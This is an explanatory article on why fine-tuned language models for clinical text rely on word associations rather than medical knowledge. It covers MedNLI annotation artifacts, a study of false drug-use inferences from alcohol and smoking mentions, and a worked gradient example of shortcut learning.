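# Why fine-tuned language models learn word associations instead of domain knowledge, and whether knowledge graphs correct this

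## What is the difference between a shortcut and domain knowledge?

Engineers train a fine-tuned language model twice, first on a very large body of ordinary text and then on a smaller set of labelled examples for one job, such as sorting hospital notes by whether the patient smokes. Such models often score well, but part of the score can come from words that merely tend to accompany the right label. Researchers call a feature of this kind a shortcut, and a model that depends on one fails on texts where the words no longer match the label. Domain knowledge, by contrast, consists of facts about how things in a field are related, such as which drug treats which disease. A model can apply these facts to new questions and new wordings. A common remedy for shortcuts is to supply such facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a link between two things. Researchers have also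 studied shortcuts in image recognition and general language tasks, but medicine is a convenient test case for the remedy because large databases of medical facts already exist.

### One note, two models

In an invented example, a clinician writes "Drinks socially. Denies illicit drugs." in the social-history section of a hospital record, which covers habits that affect health. The task is to label the note "yes" or "no" for illicit drug use, and the correct label is "no".

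Suppose two models output "no". The parsing model outputs "no" because "denies" applies to "illicit drugs". The counting model ignores word order. It starts every note at +1, adds 0.5 for "illicit" and 0.5 for "drugs", subtracts 4 for "denies", and gives "drinks" and "socially" no weight. The total is −2, and the model outputs "no" for any total below zero.

The same five words can be rearranged to read "Denies drinks. Illicit drugs socially." This is terse even for clinical shorthand, but a person can read it, and the correct label is now "yes". The parsing model outputs "yes", but the counting model adds up the same five words, gets −2 again and outputs "no". No choice of weights would let it label both notes correctly, because any sum over the words is the same for both.

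Suppose the note instead reads "Denies drinks. Cocaine socially." To label it correctly, a model must work out what the denial covers and also know that cocaine is an illicit drug, which the note doesn't state. These abilities are separate, and a model may have either without the other. The parsing model could interpret the denial correctly and still get the label wrong. One correct label is also weak evidence that a model knows what cocaine is. If it gets "cocaine" right but "crack" wrong, it may have learned to associate the word "cocaine" with the label without learning much about drugs.

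### How fine-tuning changes a model

Pretraining uses text that nobody has labelled. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the two usual exercises, which are predicting the next word and predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides. BERT, a Google model of the second type, is small and old by present standards, but its training is easy to follow. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, picking 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random for the model to predict. Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network that store whatever it has learned about grammar or about cocaine. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million of them.

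To fine-tune a model, Devlin and colleagues start with its pretrained parameters, add one new layer, and then adjust all the parameters using labelled data.

The network converts the note $x$ into a vector $C$, which in the smaller BERT is a list of 768 numbers. The new layer, called the classification head, holds a table of weights $W$ with one row for each label. Multiplying $C$ by those rows gives one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

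$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top})$$

With two labels the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, a tiny addition to the 110 million already in place.

The training program then compares these probabilities with the label a person gave the note. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label:

$$L = -\log p(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)$$

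A probability of 0.6 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Next the program computes the gradient, which records for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It moves all the parameters, written together as $\theta$, a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. For their main set of language tasks, Devlin and colleagues chose learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005, fed in 32 examples at a time, and went through each dataset three times.

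Fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in small steps, and it can weaken associations as well as add them. If pretraining tied the word "cocaine" strongly to drug use, and the labelled notes describe many patients who deny using cocaine, fine-tuning will tend to weaken that association.

The loss depends only on the probability a model gives to a note's label. The person who labelled the invented note "no" did so because of the denial, but the formula doesn't include that reason. If the parsing model and the counting model both give "no" a probability of 0.9, both have a loss of 0.11.

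### Why test data from the same source can miss the difference

The usual check is to set aside a random sample of labelled notes before training and measure the model's accuracy on them afterwards. The model wasn't trained on these notes, which guards against memorisation. But they come from the same clinicians as the training notes and contain the same habitual phrasing.

Suppose that of 1,000 test notes, 600 contain "denies", 600 carry the label "no", and 590 have both. If the word and label were unrelated, about 360 notes would have both (60% of 60%). Co-occurrence means this excess over chance, where $P(\text{word}, \text{label})$ is larger than $P(\text{word}) \times P(\text{label})$. The counting model, whose output depends only on whether "denies" is present, gets 980 of the 1,000 notes right, while a flawless parsing model gets all 1,000 right.

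That leaves two percentage points between a model that handles denial and one that cannot. In general, the accuracies of two models $A$ and $B$ can differ by no more than the share of test notes on which their outputs differ:

$$|\mathrm{acc}(A) - \mathrm{acc}(B)| \le P(A(x) \neq B(x))$$

A few misspelt notes or wrong labels could easily hide the two-point gap, and if the clinicians never broke the pattern, the gap would be zero. Collecting more notes from the same hospital doesn't help much either, because it makes the 98% estimate more precise without showing how the model reached it.

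Both models might then be used at a second hospital, where clinicians write "no drug use" and keep "denies" mostly for symptoms, so that "denies" appears in half the notes under each label. A difference like this between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. The counting model's accuracy would fall to 50%, no better than chance. The parsing model should stay accurate if it can handle the new phrasing.

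Robustness is how well a model's accuracy holds when a shortcut is gone or no longer helps. An experimenter can remove the shortcut (by replacing "denies" with another wording), make it uninformative (as at the second hospital), or reverse it by testing only on notes where the usual pairing of word and label fails. The counting model would get every note in a reversed set wrong. But high robustness alone does not show domain knowledge. A model that outputs "no" for every note is useless, yet its accuracy stays the same when "denies" is replaced.

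### Where the term "shortcut learning" came from

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed "shortcut learning" as a common term for problems that researchers had been studying separately as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language). They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They also described similar behaviour outside computing. In one story, rats appeared to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour, until the experimenters found that the animals were smelling the paint.

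The toy example from Geirhos and colleagues has the same structure as the invented note. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated the shape. People would sort by shape, but nothing in the training pictures showed that this was the intended rule. For language, Geirhos and colleagues cite BERT. In one dataset of arguments, detecting the word "not" was enough to pick the right line of argument more often than chance.

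*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold at test time. This places the shortcut in the data, whereas the 2020 definition placed it in the model's rule. For text, it is clearest to call the feature (here "denies") the shortcut and to ask separately whether a given model uses it.

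### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement "the model learned a shortcut instead of the facts" combines three claims: the data contain a shortcut, the model uses it, and the model lacks the facts.

An experimenter can check whether the data contain a shortcut by counting, without using the model in question. The 590 notes, against an expected 360, already show one. Another way is to train a deliberately limited model that is given only the unordered words. If it scores well, the words are enough for a high score, but a more capable model trained on the same notes may not rely on them. The parsing model, for example, could have been trained on exactly those notes.

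Testing whether a model uses the shortcut requires changing the input and observing the output. Replacing "denies" with "reports no" keeps the meaning, so the label should stay the same. If the five words are rearranged so that the meaning flips, the label should flip too. A drop in accuracy at a second hospital is weaker evidence, because the patients, abbreviations and labelling rules may have changed along with the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the way a model combines features into a decision.

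Whether the model lacks the fact is a separate question. To answer it, the experimenter has to test for the fact where the shortcut doesn't help, by asking in several wordings whether cocaine is an illicit drug and by using notes whose label depends on the answer. A model can rely on "denies" for every note in the test set even though its pretrained parameters encode the fact about cocaine, because fine-tuning never required it to use that fact. A model may also lack a fact and have no shortcut to use instead, in which case it guesses. A wrong answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the fact is missing, since a model can fail on an awkward wording and still answer a plainer one correctly.

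### Knowledge graphs and the medical databases

In *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge*, Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues (2021) formally describe a knowledge graph as a set of triples, each joining two concepts by a named relation. A medical example, from *A review of feature selection strategies utilizing graph data structures*, is (cyclophosphamide, treats, cancer). Cyclophosphamide, a chemotherapy drug, is the head entity, "treats" is the relation and cancer is the tail entity. Co-occurrence leaves out the name of the relation. In medical writing, "cyclophosphamide" appears with both "cancer" and "nausea", but the drug treats cancer and causes nausea.

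The largest relevant store of medical relations is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. UMLS is mainly a vocabulary and only secondarily a graph. Its main component, the Metathesaurus, groups the different names for each concept and records relations between concepts. The National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) puts the size at about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names, from 195 source vocabularies. The names are useful for entity linking, which means matching a phrase in a text to the right node of a graph. This is difficult because a string such as "cold" can have more than one meaning.

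The relations in UMLS come from its source vocabularies. The National Library of Medicine's *MED-RT (Medication Reference Terminology)* lists those from one drug terminology, including `may_treat`, `may_prevent` and `contraindicated_with_disease`. According to the library's *UMLS® Reference Manual* (2009), when two vocabularies contain conflicting relationships between the same two concepts, the Metathesaurus includes both, so UMLS is not a single agreed account of medicine.

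*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes PrimeKG, a graph assembled from 20 sources, with 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 relationships covering 17,080 diseases. Its links between drugs and diseases distinguish approved uses, off-label uses and conditions in which doctors should avoid the drug. A graph like this contains editorial choices as well as facts, because merging the sources meant deciding what counts as one disease, and the sources classify diseases very differently. For autism, Chandak and colleagues found 192 subtypes in UMLS, 37 in the disease catalogue MONDO and 6 entries in the rare-disease database Orphanet, whereas clinical research has identified three subtypes.

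MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), by contrast, holds hospital records, which researchers use for the text and the labels. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that the notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports, with three underscores in place of names and other identifying details. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement before they get access. An earlier version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 40,000 patients. In *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) report that version 3 of the dataset covers 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospital stays between 2008 and 2022. All of them come from one medical centre in Boston, so a random split of the notes is a same-source test, which cannot distinguish the parsing model from the counting model.

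### Two questions

The two research questions are whether fine-tuned models rely on word associations when a task requires domain knowledge, and whether a knowledge graph corrects this. Many proposals go directly from the first question to the second, as if a model that uses the wrong evidence must lack facts.

If the counting model were given every triple in UMLS but its weights stayed the same, its total for "Denies drinks. Illicit drugs socially." would still be −2 and its output would still be "no". The mistake is about what "denies" applies to in this patient's note, and no database of medical facts records that.

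A triple linking cocaine to illicit drugs is at least relevant to "Denies drinks. Cocaine socially." But the model also has to use the triple, whether engineers put it in the input text, the internal vectors or the training data. If "denies" already brings the loss close to zero on nearly every training note, fine-tuning does little to make the model use anything else. Even if accuracy rises with the graph, the cause could be the extra parameters or training time that often come with it. One way to check is to repeat the experiment with scrambled triples that link drugs to the wrong diseases. If accuracy rises by the same amount, the facts in the graph did not cause the gain.

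## What misleading associations does labelled clinical text contain, and do models use them?

Real clinical datasets contain shortcuts too. One of the best documented is in MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs that doctors wrote for training and testing language models. Simple word counts can reveal this shortcut, but not whether a modern fine-tuned model relies on it. A 2025 study of drug use in hospital notes tested more directly whether models rely on shortcuts, by deleting the suspect words and checking whether the models' answers changed.

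### How doctors wrote MedNLI

MedNLI tests natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, took the first sentences from the "Past Medical History" sections of MIMIC-III, the older version of the Boston hospital records. For each first sentence, a clinician wrote three second sentences, one definitely true of the patient, one possibly true and one definitely false. Four clinicians worked through 4,683 first sentences in six weeks, which gave 14,049 pairs, 1,422 of them in the test set.

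Many of the pairs require medical knowledge. One record line reports raised ALT, AST and lactate, and the sentence it implies is "patient has abnormal lfts". To label this pair correctly by reasoning, a model has to know that ALT and AST are liver function tests (lfts). In a pilot, two radiologists labelled each other's pairs and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). They disagreed mostly over whether a sentence was definitely true or only maybe true.

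Every record line appears once under each label, so the first sentence alone says nothing about the answer. Ideally the second sentence alone wouldn't either, since "Patient has hypertension" is true of some patients and false of others. But when Romanov and Shivade gave a model only the second sentence, it scored 61.9, while guessing would score 33.3. (The score is micro-F1, which here equals the percentage of correct labels.)

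### The telltale words

Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, went looking for the words responsible. Their method came from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, who had found the same problem in everyday English. For each word and label they calculated the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{word}, \text{label})}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{label})}$$

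A PMI above zero means that two things occur together more often than they would by chance. For "denies" and "no" in the invented hospital notes, the PMI is log₂(590/360), or about 0.71. In MedNLI each label covers a third of the pairs, so a word that appears under only one label has a PMI of log₂ 3, or about 1.58, with that label.

A word that appears five times, always under one label, would get the same score of 1.58 as a word that appears 500 times, always under one label. To favour the more frequent word, Herlihy and Rudinger added 50 to every count, which lowers the first score to about 0.09 but the second only to about 1.34. They also treated multi-word medical phrases as single words and ignored any word or phrase that occurred fewer than five times.

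The words suggested that the clinicians had developed a habit for each label. To check this, Herlihy and Rudinger matched the terms in both sentences to MeSH, a medical vocabulary that runs from general categories down to specific ones. They could then automatically find the sentence pairs that fitted each habit and count their labels.

| Label | Some telltale words | Habit | Share of pairs fitting the habit that have this label |
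|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | comorbidities, high risk, possible, responsive | Replace a specific term with a general one | 45.2% |
| Neutral | smoking, obesity, joint pain, brain injury | Suggest a probable cause | 57.8% |
| Contradiction | normal heart rhythm, normal creatinine, no treatment | Say that everything is fine | 83.8% |

If the habits were unrelated to the labels, each share would be about a third. The "everything is fine" habit is by far the strongest. Writing that test results are normal is an easy way to contradict an intensive-care patient's record, and the clinicians did it often. But the individual words are rare. "Smoking", the most common of those listed, appears in only 0.42% of the neutral training sentences, so a model would need many small cues to predict the labels well.

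The instructions to the clinicians may have encouraged these habits. For the line "Patient has type II diabetes", the example of a true sentence was "Patient suffers from a chronic condition", which replaces a specific term with a general one. The "maybe" example was that the patient has hypertension, which often accompanies diabetes, and the false example was that the patient's insulin levels are normal without medication. Gururangan and colleagues noticed something similar in SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions. Its instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most closely tied to entailment. Neither team tested whether different instructions would change the habits, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

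These pairs are labelled correctly. Clindamycin is an antibiotic, so a sentence that replaces "clindamycin" with "an antibiotic" is entailed by the original. But a model can learn to associate general words like "antibiotics" with entailment without checking which drug the record mentions. This shortcut is hard to remove because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, discarding the easy pairs would also discard true facts of this kind. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

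### Does a fine-tuned model use the shortcut in MedNLI?

Herlihy and Rudinger trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the second sentences alone. It scored 62.6 on the test set. It did best on contradictions, finding 73% of them, and worst on entailments, finding 54%. With both sentences as input, its score fell to 51. The classifier has no good way to compare two sentences, and each record line appears equally often under all three labels, so the extra words are mostly noise.

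They then built a harder subset with a program that trains 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and tests them on the rest. The program sets aside pairs that more than three-quarters of the classifiers label correctly, then repeats the process on what remains. On the remaining hard pairs, fastText scored 40 when given only the second sentence, while always choosing the most common label would score 37. The scores on the full, easy and hard sets imply that only about a tenth of the test pairs were hard, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. The drop to 40 is also unsurprising, because the filter had removed the pairs that simple classifiers get right.

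MedNLI contains a shortcut, but a fine-tuned transformer (the type of network behind BERT and most current language models) can compare the two sentences instead of using it. Fine-tuned versions of BERT score above 80 on MedNLI, so they probably use the record for many pairs. They could still be relying on words associated with a label for the rest, and Herlihy and Rudinger did not test a transformer on the hard subset.

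The closest evidence comes from Gururangan and colleagues, who tested three neural networks, none of them a pretrained transformer, on pairs of everyday English sentences. They called a pair hard if fastText had mislabelled it from the second sentence alone. Accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower on the hard pairs than on the full test sets. The best network scored 86.5% on all of SNLI and 72.7% on its hard pairs. A network that relied only on word cues in the second sentence would have mislabelled most of the hard pairs, so this one must also have used the first sentence. The drop suggests that it used the cues too, although hard pairs may be hard for other reasons.

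A more direct test would keep the telltale words and change the record so that the correct label changes. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), a public competition based on reports of breast cancer trials, used a similar idea, partly out of concern about shortcut learning. The organisers altered the statements that models had to judge. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), an entrant's paper, explains the competition's two extra scores. Faithfulness measures whether a model changes its answer correctly when an alteration changes the meaning, and consistency measures whether it keeps the same answer when only the wording changes. Both suit the question better than accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but they were not measured on MedNLI's telltale words.

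### Alcohol, smoking and drug use

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, studied whether language models wrongly infer drug use from drinking or smoking in notes such as this invented one: "Drinks socially. Denies illicit drugs." They used the MIMIC-III part of the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), a collection of social-history sections labelled for substance use, work and housing. According to *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023), 1,877 of SHAC's 4,405 sections come from MIMIC-III and the rest from the University of Washington (UW).

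Each model worked in two steps. It first picked out any words in the note that referred to drugs, and then chose the patient's status from a list: current use, past use, or none/unknown. Sakib and colleagues measured the false positive rate, which is the share of notes with the correct label "none/unknown" that a model labelled as current or past use:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

$FP$ counts the wrong "current" or "past" answers and $TN$ the correct "none/unknown" answers. They chose this measure because a false record of drug use can stigmatise a patient. The rate doesn't count drug users the model misses, so a model that always answered "none" would score a perfect zero.

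A note was labelled alcohol-positive if the patient drinks or used to drink, and alcohol-negative if the patient doesn't drink or the note gives no information about drinking. A note that says "denies alcohol" is therefore alcohol-negative, even though it contains the word. Comparing the two groups compares current and former drinkers with everyone else, which is slightly different from comparing notes with and without the word "alcohol".

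The models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Qwen-72B, and Med42, a medical version of Llama. Some received only the instructions, and others also received three worked examples.

| Model and set-up | Alcohol-positive | Alcohol-negative | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Llama 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
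| Med42 70B, three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% | 50.7 |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 62.8% | 46.8% | 15.9 |
| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 35.7 |
| Llama 8B, after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.3 |

All the models falsely claimed drug use more often for drinkers than for other patients. The medical model had the widest gap, so extra medical training did not prevent the error. Giving Llama 70B three examples reduced its false claims by about the same amount in both groups, so the gap barely changed.

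### Did fine-tuning weaken the association?

Sakib and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. After fine-tuning, the model falsely recorded drug use much less often for both drinkers and non-drinkers. The false positive rate was still higher for drinkers, but the gap shrank from 35.7 percentage points to 20.3.

Fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the errors in alcohol-negative notes but only a little over half of those in alcohol-positive notes. The ratio of the error rate in alcohol-positive notes to that in alcohol-negative notes therefore rose from 1.95 (73.1/37.4) to 2.67 (32.4/12.2).

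The same pattern is stronger for smoking, where the gap fell from 40.4 points to 29.1 while the ratio rose from 2.2 to 5.0. The odds ratio, which compares wrong answers per right answer in the two groups, fell for alcohol from about 4.6 to 3.5 but rose for smoking from about 5.6 to 7.3. Whether fine-tuning "weakened the association" therefore depends partly on the measure. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would probably care most about the number of patients with a false record, which clearly fell.

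The published percentages also make it possible to separate drinkers from smokers. They fit a total of 367 notes without recorded drug use, of which 145 are alcohol-positive, 162 smoking-positive and 86 both. Simple subtraction gives the false positive rates for the four groups:

| Patient's history | Notes | Llama 8B before fine-tuning | Llama 8B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither alcohol nor smoking | 146 | 22.6% | 2.1% |
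| Alcohol only | 59 | 61.0% | 20.3% |
| Smoking only | 76 | 65.8% | 31.6% |
| Both | 86 | 81.4% | 40.7% |

After fine-tuning, 71 of the 74 remaining errors involved patients who drank or smoked. Smoking alone was associated with more errors than alcohol alone. Since 59% of the drinkers also smoked, compared with 34% of the other patients, part of the apparent alcohol effect in the earlier table reflects smoking.

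These results don't show how well the fine-tuned model finds real drug users. It may have learned to interpret the notes better, or it may just answer "current" or "past" less often. The study doesn't report the rate of missed cases, which would distinguish these two explanations.

### What else drives the errors?

Drinkers' notes may differ from other notes in many ways, so Sakib and colleagues deleted the words for alcohol and ran the models again. Across the five set-ups they tested, the error rate on alcohol-positive notes fell by 5.5 to 13.8 percentage points. For the fine-tuned Llama 8B, it fell from 32.4% (47 errors) to 26.9% (39 errors). That model's error rate on alcohol-negative notes stayed at 12.2%, so nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two groups remained. Deleting the words for smoking lowered the error rate on smoking-positive notes by only 1.9 to 4.9 points.

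The words affect the answers, but most of the errors remain without them. One reason may be that either cue can cause the error by itself. The 2025 study never deleted both at once, so when the alcohol words were removed from the note of a patient who also smoked, the smoking words remained. A follow-up, *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), reports that removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed the drug-use answer of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been fine-tuned, in 31.7% of cases. This is good evidence that the model depends on those mentions, although the figure includes changes in both directions and the paper does not compare the result with deleting unrelated words.

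Deleting words can also distort a note's meaning. One of the study's made-up examples reads "Patient occasionally uses alcohol. Denies any illicit drug use." Deleting only "alcohol" leaves "Patient occasionally uses" as the first sentence, which sounds more like drug use than the original did. Similar distortions may explain why deleting the alcohol words raised Llama 70B's error rate on alcohol-negative notes from 11.7% to 16.2% when it had three examples. If so, the deletion test understates how much the models rely on those words.

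Some models may also have used the wrong definition of "drug". In ordinary English, alcohol and nicotine are drugs, and the first step is to find "all Drug text spans". A model that picks out "alcohol" and marks it as current use has made an error of definition, not assumed that drinkers take cocaine. The improvement from three examples fits this explanation. The explanation is less convincing for the fine-tuned model, which could have learned the definition from its many labelled notes.

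Some notes are also harder than others. In a competition that Lybarger and colleagues ran on SHAC, the best systems did worse on notes with several events of the same type. One difficult note recorded both a denial of drug use and a positive drug test. "None" was the easiest substance-use label, because clinicians usually write it in short, standard phrases such as "Denies EtOH" (alcohol). *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Augment Structured Social Determinants of Health Data* (2022) also lists histories of several substances, and conflicts between the patient's account and the record, among the difficult cases. People who drink and smoke probably have more notes like these. Sakib and colleagues did not compare notes of similar length and complexity, or add a sentence about drinking to notes without one. Either test could separate the effect of difficulty from that of the shortcut.

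### Differences between men and women

Sakib and colleagues also found more false positives for men in most set-ups. Among alcohol-positive patients, Llama 70B given only instructions had a false positive rate of 71.2% for men and 53.7% for women. Fine-tuned Llama 8B still had a higher rate for men (36.5%) than for women (22.0%). Qwen had a higher rate for women on alcohol-positive notes (68.3%, compared with 60.6% for men), so the bias against men isn't uniform.

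The percentages imply that the alcohol-positive group included only 41 women, and a 15-point difference between groups of this size could be chance. The fine-tuned model's smoking-positive gap, 42.9% against 24.6%, is less likely to be chance. But the study compares different patients' notes, and the men's notes may have described heavier or more complicated substance use. Changing only the patient's gender in the same note would be a better test, and the 2026 follow-up does this for other diagnoses.

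Sakib and colleagues suggest that gender and substance cues amplify each other, but their figures for patients who both drink and smoke can't support this because they conflict with the main results. For Qwen, the rates are 27.3% for women and 30.8% for men, yet the main results give 57.0% for the whole group, and an overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both of its parts.

### Step-by-step prompts and warnings

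Instructions can lower the error rate without any training. When Sakib and colleagues asked Llama 70B to find the relevant information and explain its reasoning before answering, the error rate for drinkers was 33.8%, compared with 66.2% with plain instructions. The gap between drinkers and others narrowed from 36.6 points to 27.0. But the step-by-step prompt also included worked examples, which alone lowered the rate for drinkers to 48.3%, so a fairer estimate of the benefit of the step-by-step instructions is about 14.5 points.

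A second prompt targeted the suspected shortcut directly by warning the model never to assume that one behaviour implies another. With this prompt, the alcohol-positive rate was 40.7% and the alcohol-negative rate was 5.4%. The gap of 35.3 points is almost as wide as with no warning, so the warning seems to have made the model more cautious about everyone. It had very little effect on Med42, lowering the alcohol-positive rate from 66.9% to 62.8%.

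Step-by-step prompting can also make right answers wrong. In the 2026 follow-up, Sakib and colleagues tried it with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on a task about 16 diseases. It corrected 35.7% of the wrong answers but changed 47.5% of the right ones to wrong. A prompt that lowers false positives on one task therefore needs to be tested again on the next, counting both the answers it corrects and the answers it makes wrong.

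### Where the associations come from

MedNLI's telltale words come from annotators, who had to write thousands of sentences and found quick ways to do it. SHAC's annotators only labelled existing notes, so such shortcuts can't explain the link between alcohol and drugs. However, *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (2020) reports that a program selected about 71% of SHAC's training notes to include varied and uncertain cases, and that this raised the share with substance use. Lybarger and colleagues add that it raised the share with use of several substances. The selection helps models learn about rare cases, but it may also make alcohol and drug use appear together more often than in the hospital's notes as a whole.

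Doctors at a hospital in Bern often list a stroke patient's other illnesses and risk factors together in one section. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* suggests that a model fine-tuned on these notes may come to depend on this grouping. The model, a version of Mistral, had a macro-F1 of 0.92 on Bern notes and 0.88 on MIMIC-IV notes, a modest drop that could have other causes, such as differences in patients or vocabulary. In social-history sections, drinking, smoking and drug use also usually appear within a line or two of each other.

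Templates and house style can reveal which hospital a note came from, and a classifier can use that as a shortcut. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, found drug use in 41.1% of SHAC's UW notes but only 19.8% of its MIMIC notes, probably because of how the two samples were chosen. A classifier trained on both can therefore gain accuracy by associating UW's style with drug use. When Ding and colleagues changed the mix so that more of the positive test notes came from MIMIC, an ordinary classifier performed worse. A version that adjusted for the hospital was less affected, which suggests that the ordinary one had been relying on the source.

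A template can also mislead a model that wasn't trained on it. UW notes sometimes contain headings such as "Drug Use:" that are left blank. In the competition that Lybarger and colleagues describe, systems trained only on MIMIC notes treated some of these blanks as evidence of substance use. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) lists templates, separators and repeated boilerplate as possible shortcuts in mortality prediction.

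Finally, a model can already have an association from pretraining. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) gives the hypothetical case of a BERT model fine-tuned to predict violence. If clinicians use more negative language about Black patients, and BERT already links such language to violence, the model may overpredict violence for those patients. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the drug-use study offers some support for the general idea. Llama 8B had a gap of 35.7 points before Sakib and colleagues fine-tuned it on SHAC, so the gap must have come from earlier training or from the notes and prompt. Sakib and colleagues suspect pretraining, though they did not examine the pretraining text. If they are right, the labelled notes partly corrected an association that the model already had. The associations in MedNLI, by contrast, are in the labelled pairs,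 so a model would learn them during fine-tuning.

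## Why does fine-tuning pick up the easy association first?

Early in fine-tuning, a model can lower its loss faster by relying on a word that strongly signals the right label than by using a clinical fact it represents only weakly. Once the word has lowered the loss on most notes, the model learns little else from them. Much of the correction then has to come from the few notes in which the word and the label disagree. A small calculation shows how this happens and when fine-tuning should instead weaken an association, as it did with alcohol and drug use in the hospital notes that Sakib and colleagues studied.

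### A worked example

Suppose a model labels notes +1 for "no drug use" and −1 for "drug use", using only two features. The shortcut feature, $s$, is +1 if the note contains "denies" and −1 if it doesn't. It matches the label in 90% of notes. The clinical feature, $t$, represents whether the note as a whole indicates drug use. Its sign always matches the label, but the network represents it weakly, so its value is +0.3 or −0.3.

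The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss takes a form called the logistic loss, where $y$ is the correct label:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-y(w_s s + w_t t)}\right)$$

Each note pulls on each weight in the direction that would lower its own loss. The pull equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, multiplied by $y$ and by the value of the feature. Both weights start at zero, so the model at first gives the wrong label a probability of 0.5 on every note. The average pulls are:

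- on the shortcut weight, 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40
- on the clinical weight, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

The less reliable feature has the stronger pull because the clinical feature is faint, with a strength of only 0.3. If that strength were above 0.8, the clinical feature would have the stronger pull from the start.

Real training takes many tiny steps, but one large step with a learning rate of 3.75 keeps the arithmetic short. It moves the weights to 1.5 and about 0.56. In the 90% of notes where "denies" agrees with the label, the two features now add up to 1.5 + 0.17 = 1.67 in favour of the right label, and the probability of the wrong label drops to 0.16. In the other 10%, the total is −1.5 + 0.17 = −1.33, and the probability of the wrong label rises to 0.79. The pull on the clinical weight is now:

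$$0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.16 + 0.1 \times 0.79) \approx 0.07$$

That is less than half of what it was, although the model has barely begun to use the clinical feature. Without the shortcut, the pull at the same clinical weight would still be 0.14. The notes that break the shortcut are a tenth of the data, but they now supply 36% of the remaining pull. (With small steps, the clinical weight would be about 0.85 by the time the shortcut weight reached 1.5, and the pull would be about 0.06.)

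### What more training does

The table continues the example with steps of the same size. "Push" is a feature's weight multiplied by its strength, which is how far the feature moves the total.

| Steps | Push from "denies" | Push from clinical feature | Pull on clinical weight | Share of that pull from exceptions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 36% | 90% |
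| 5 | 1.90 | 0.42 | 0.049 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.81 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 52% | 90% |
| 29 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.029 | 52% | 100% |

From step 29 on, the clinical feature outweighs "denies" and the model labels every note correctly. In this simple linear case, if training continued forever, the shortcut weight would settle near 1.1 while the clinical weight kept growing. The shortcut's share of the total would shrink towards zero, which would remove it for practical purposes.

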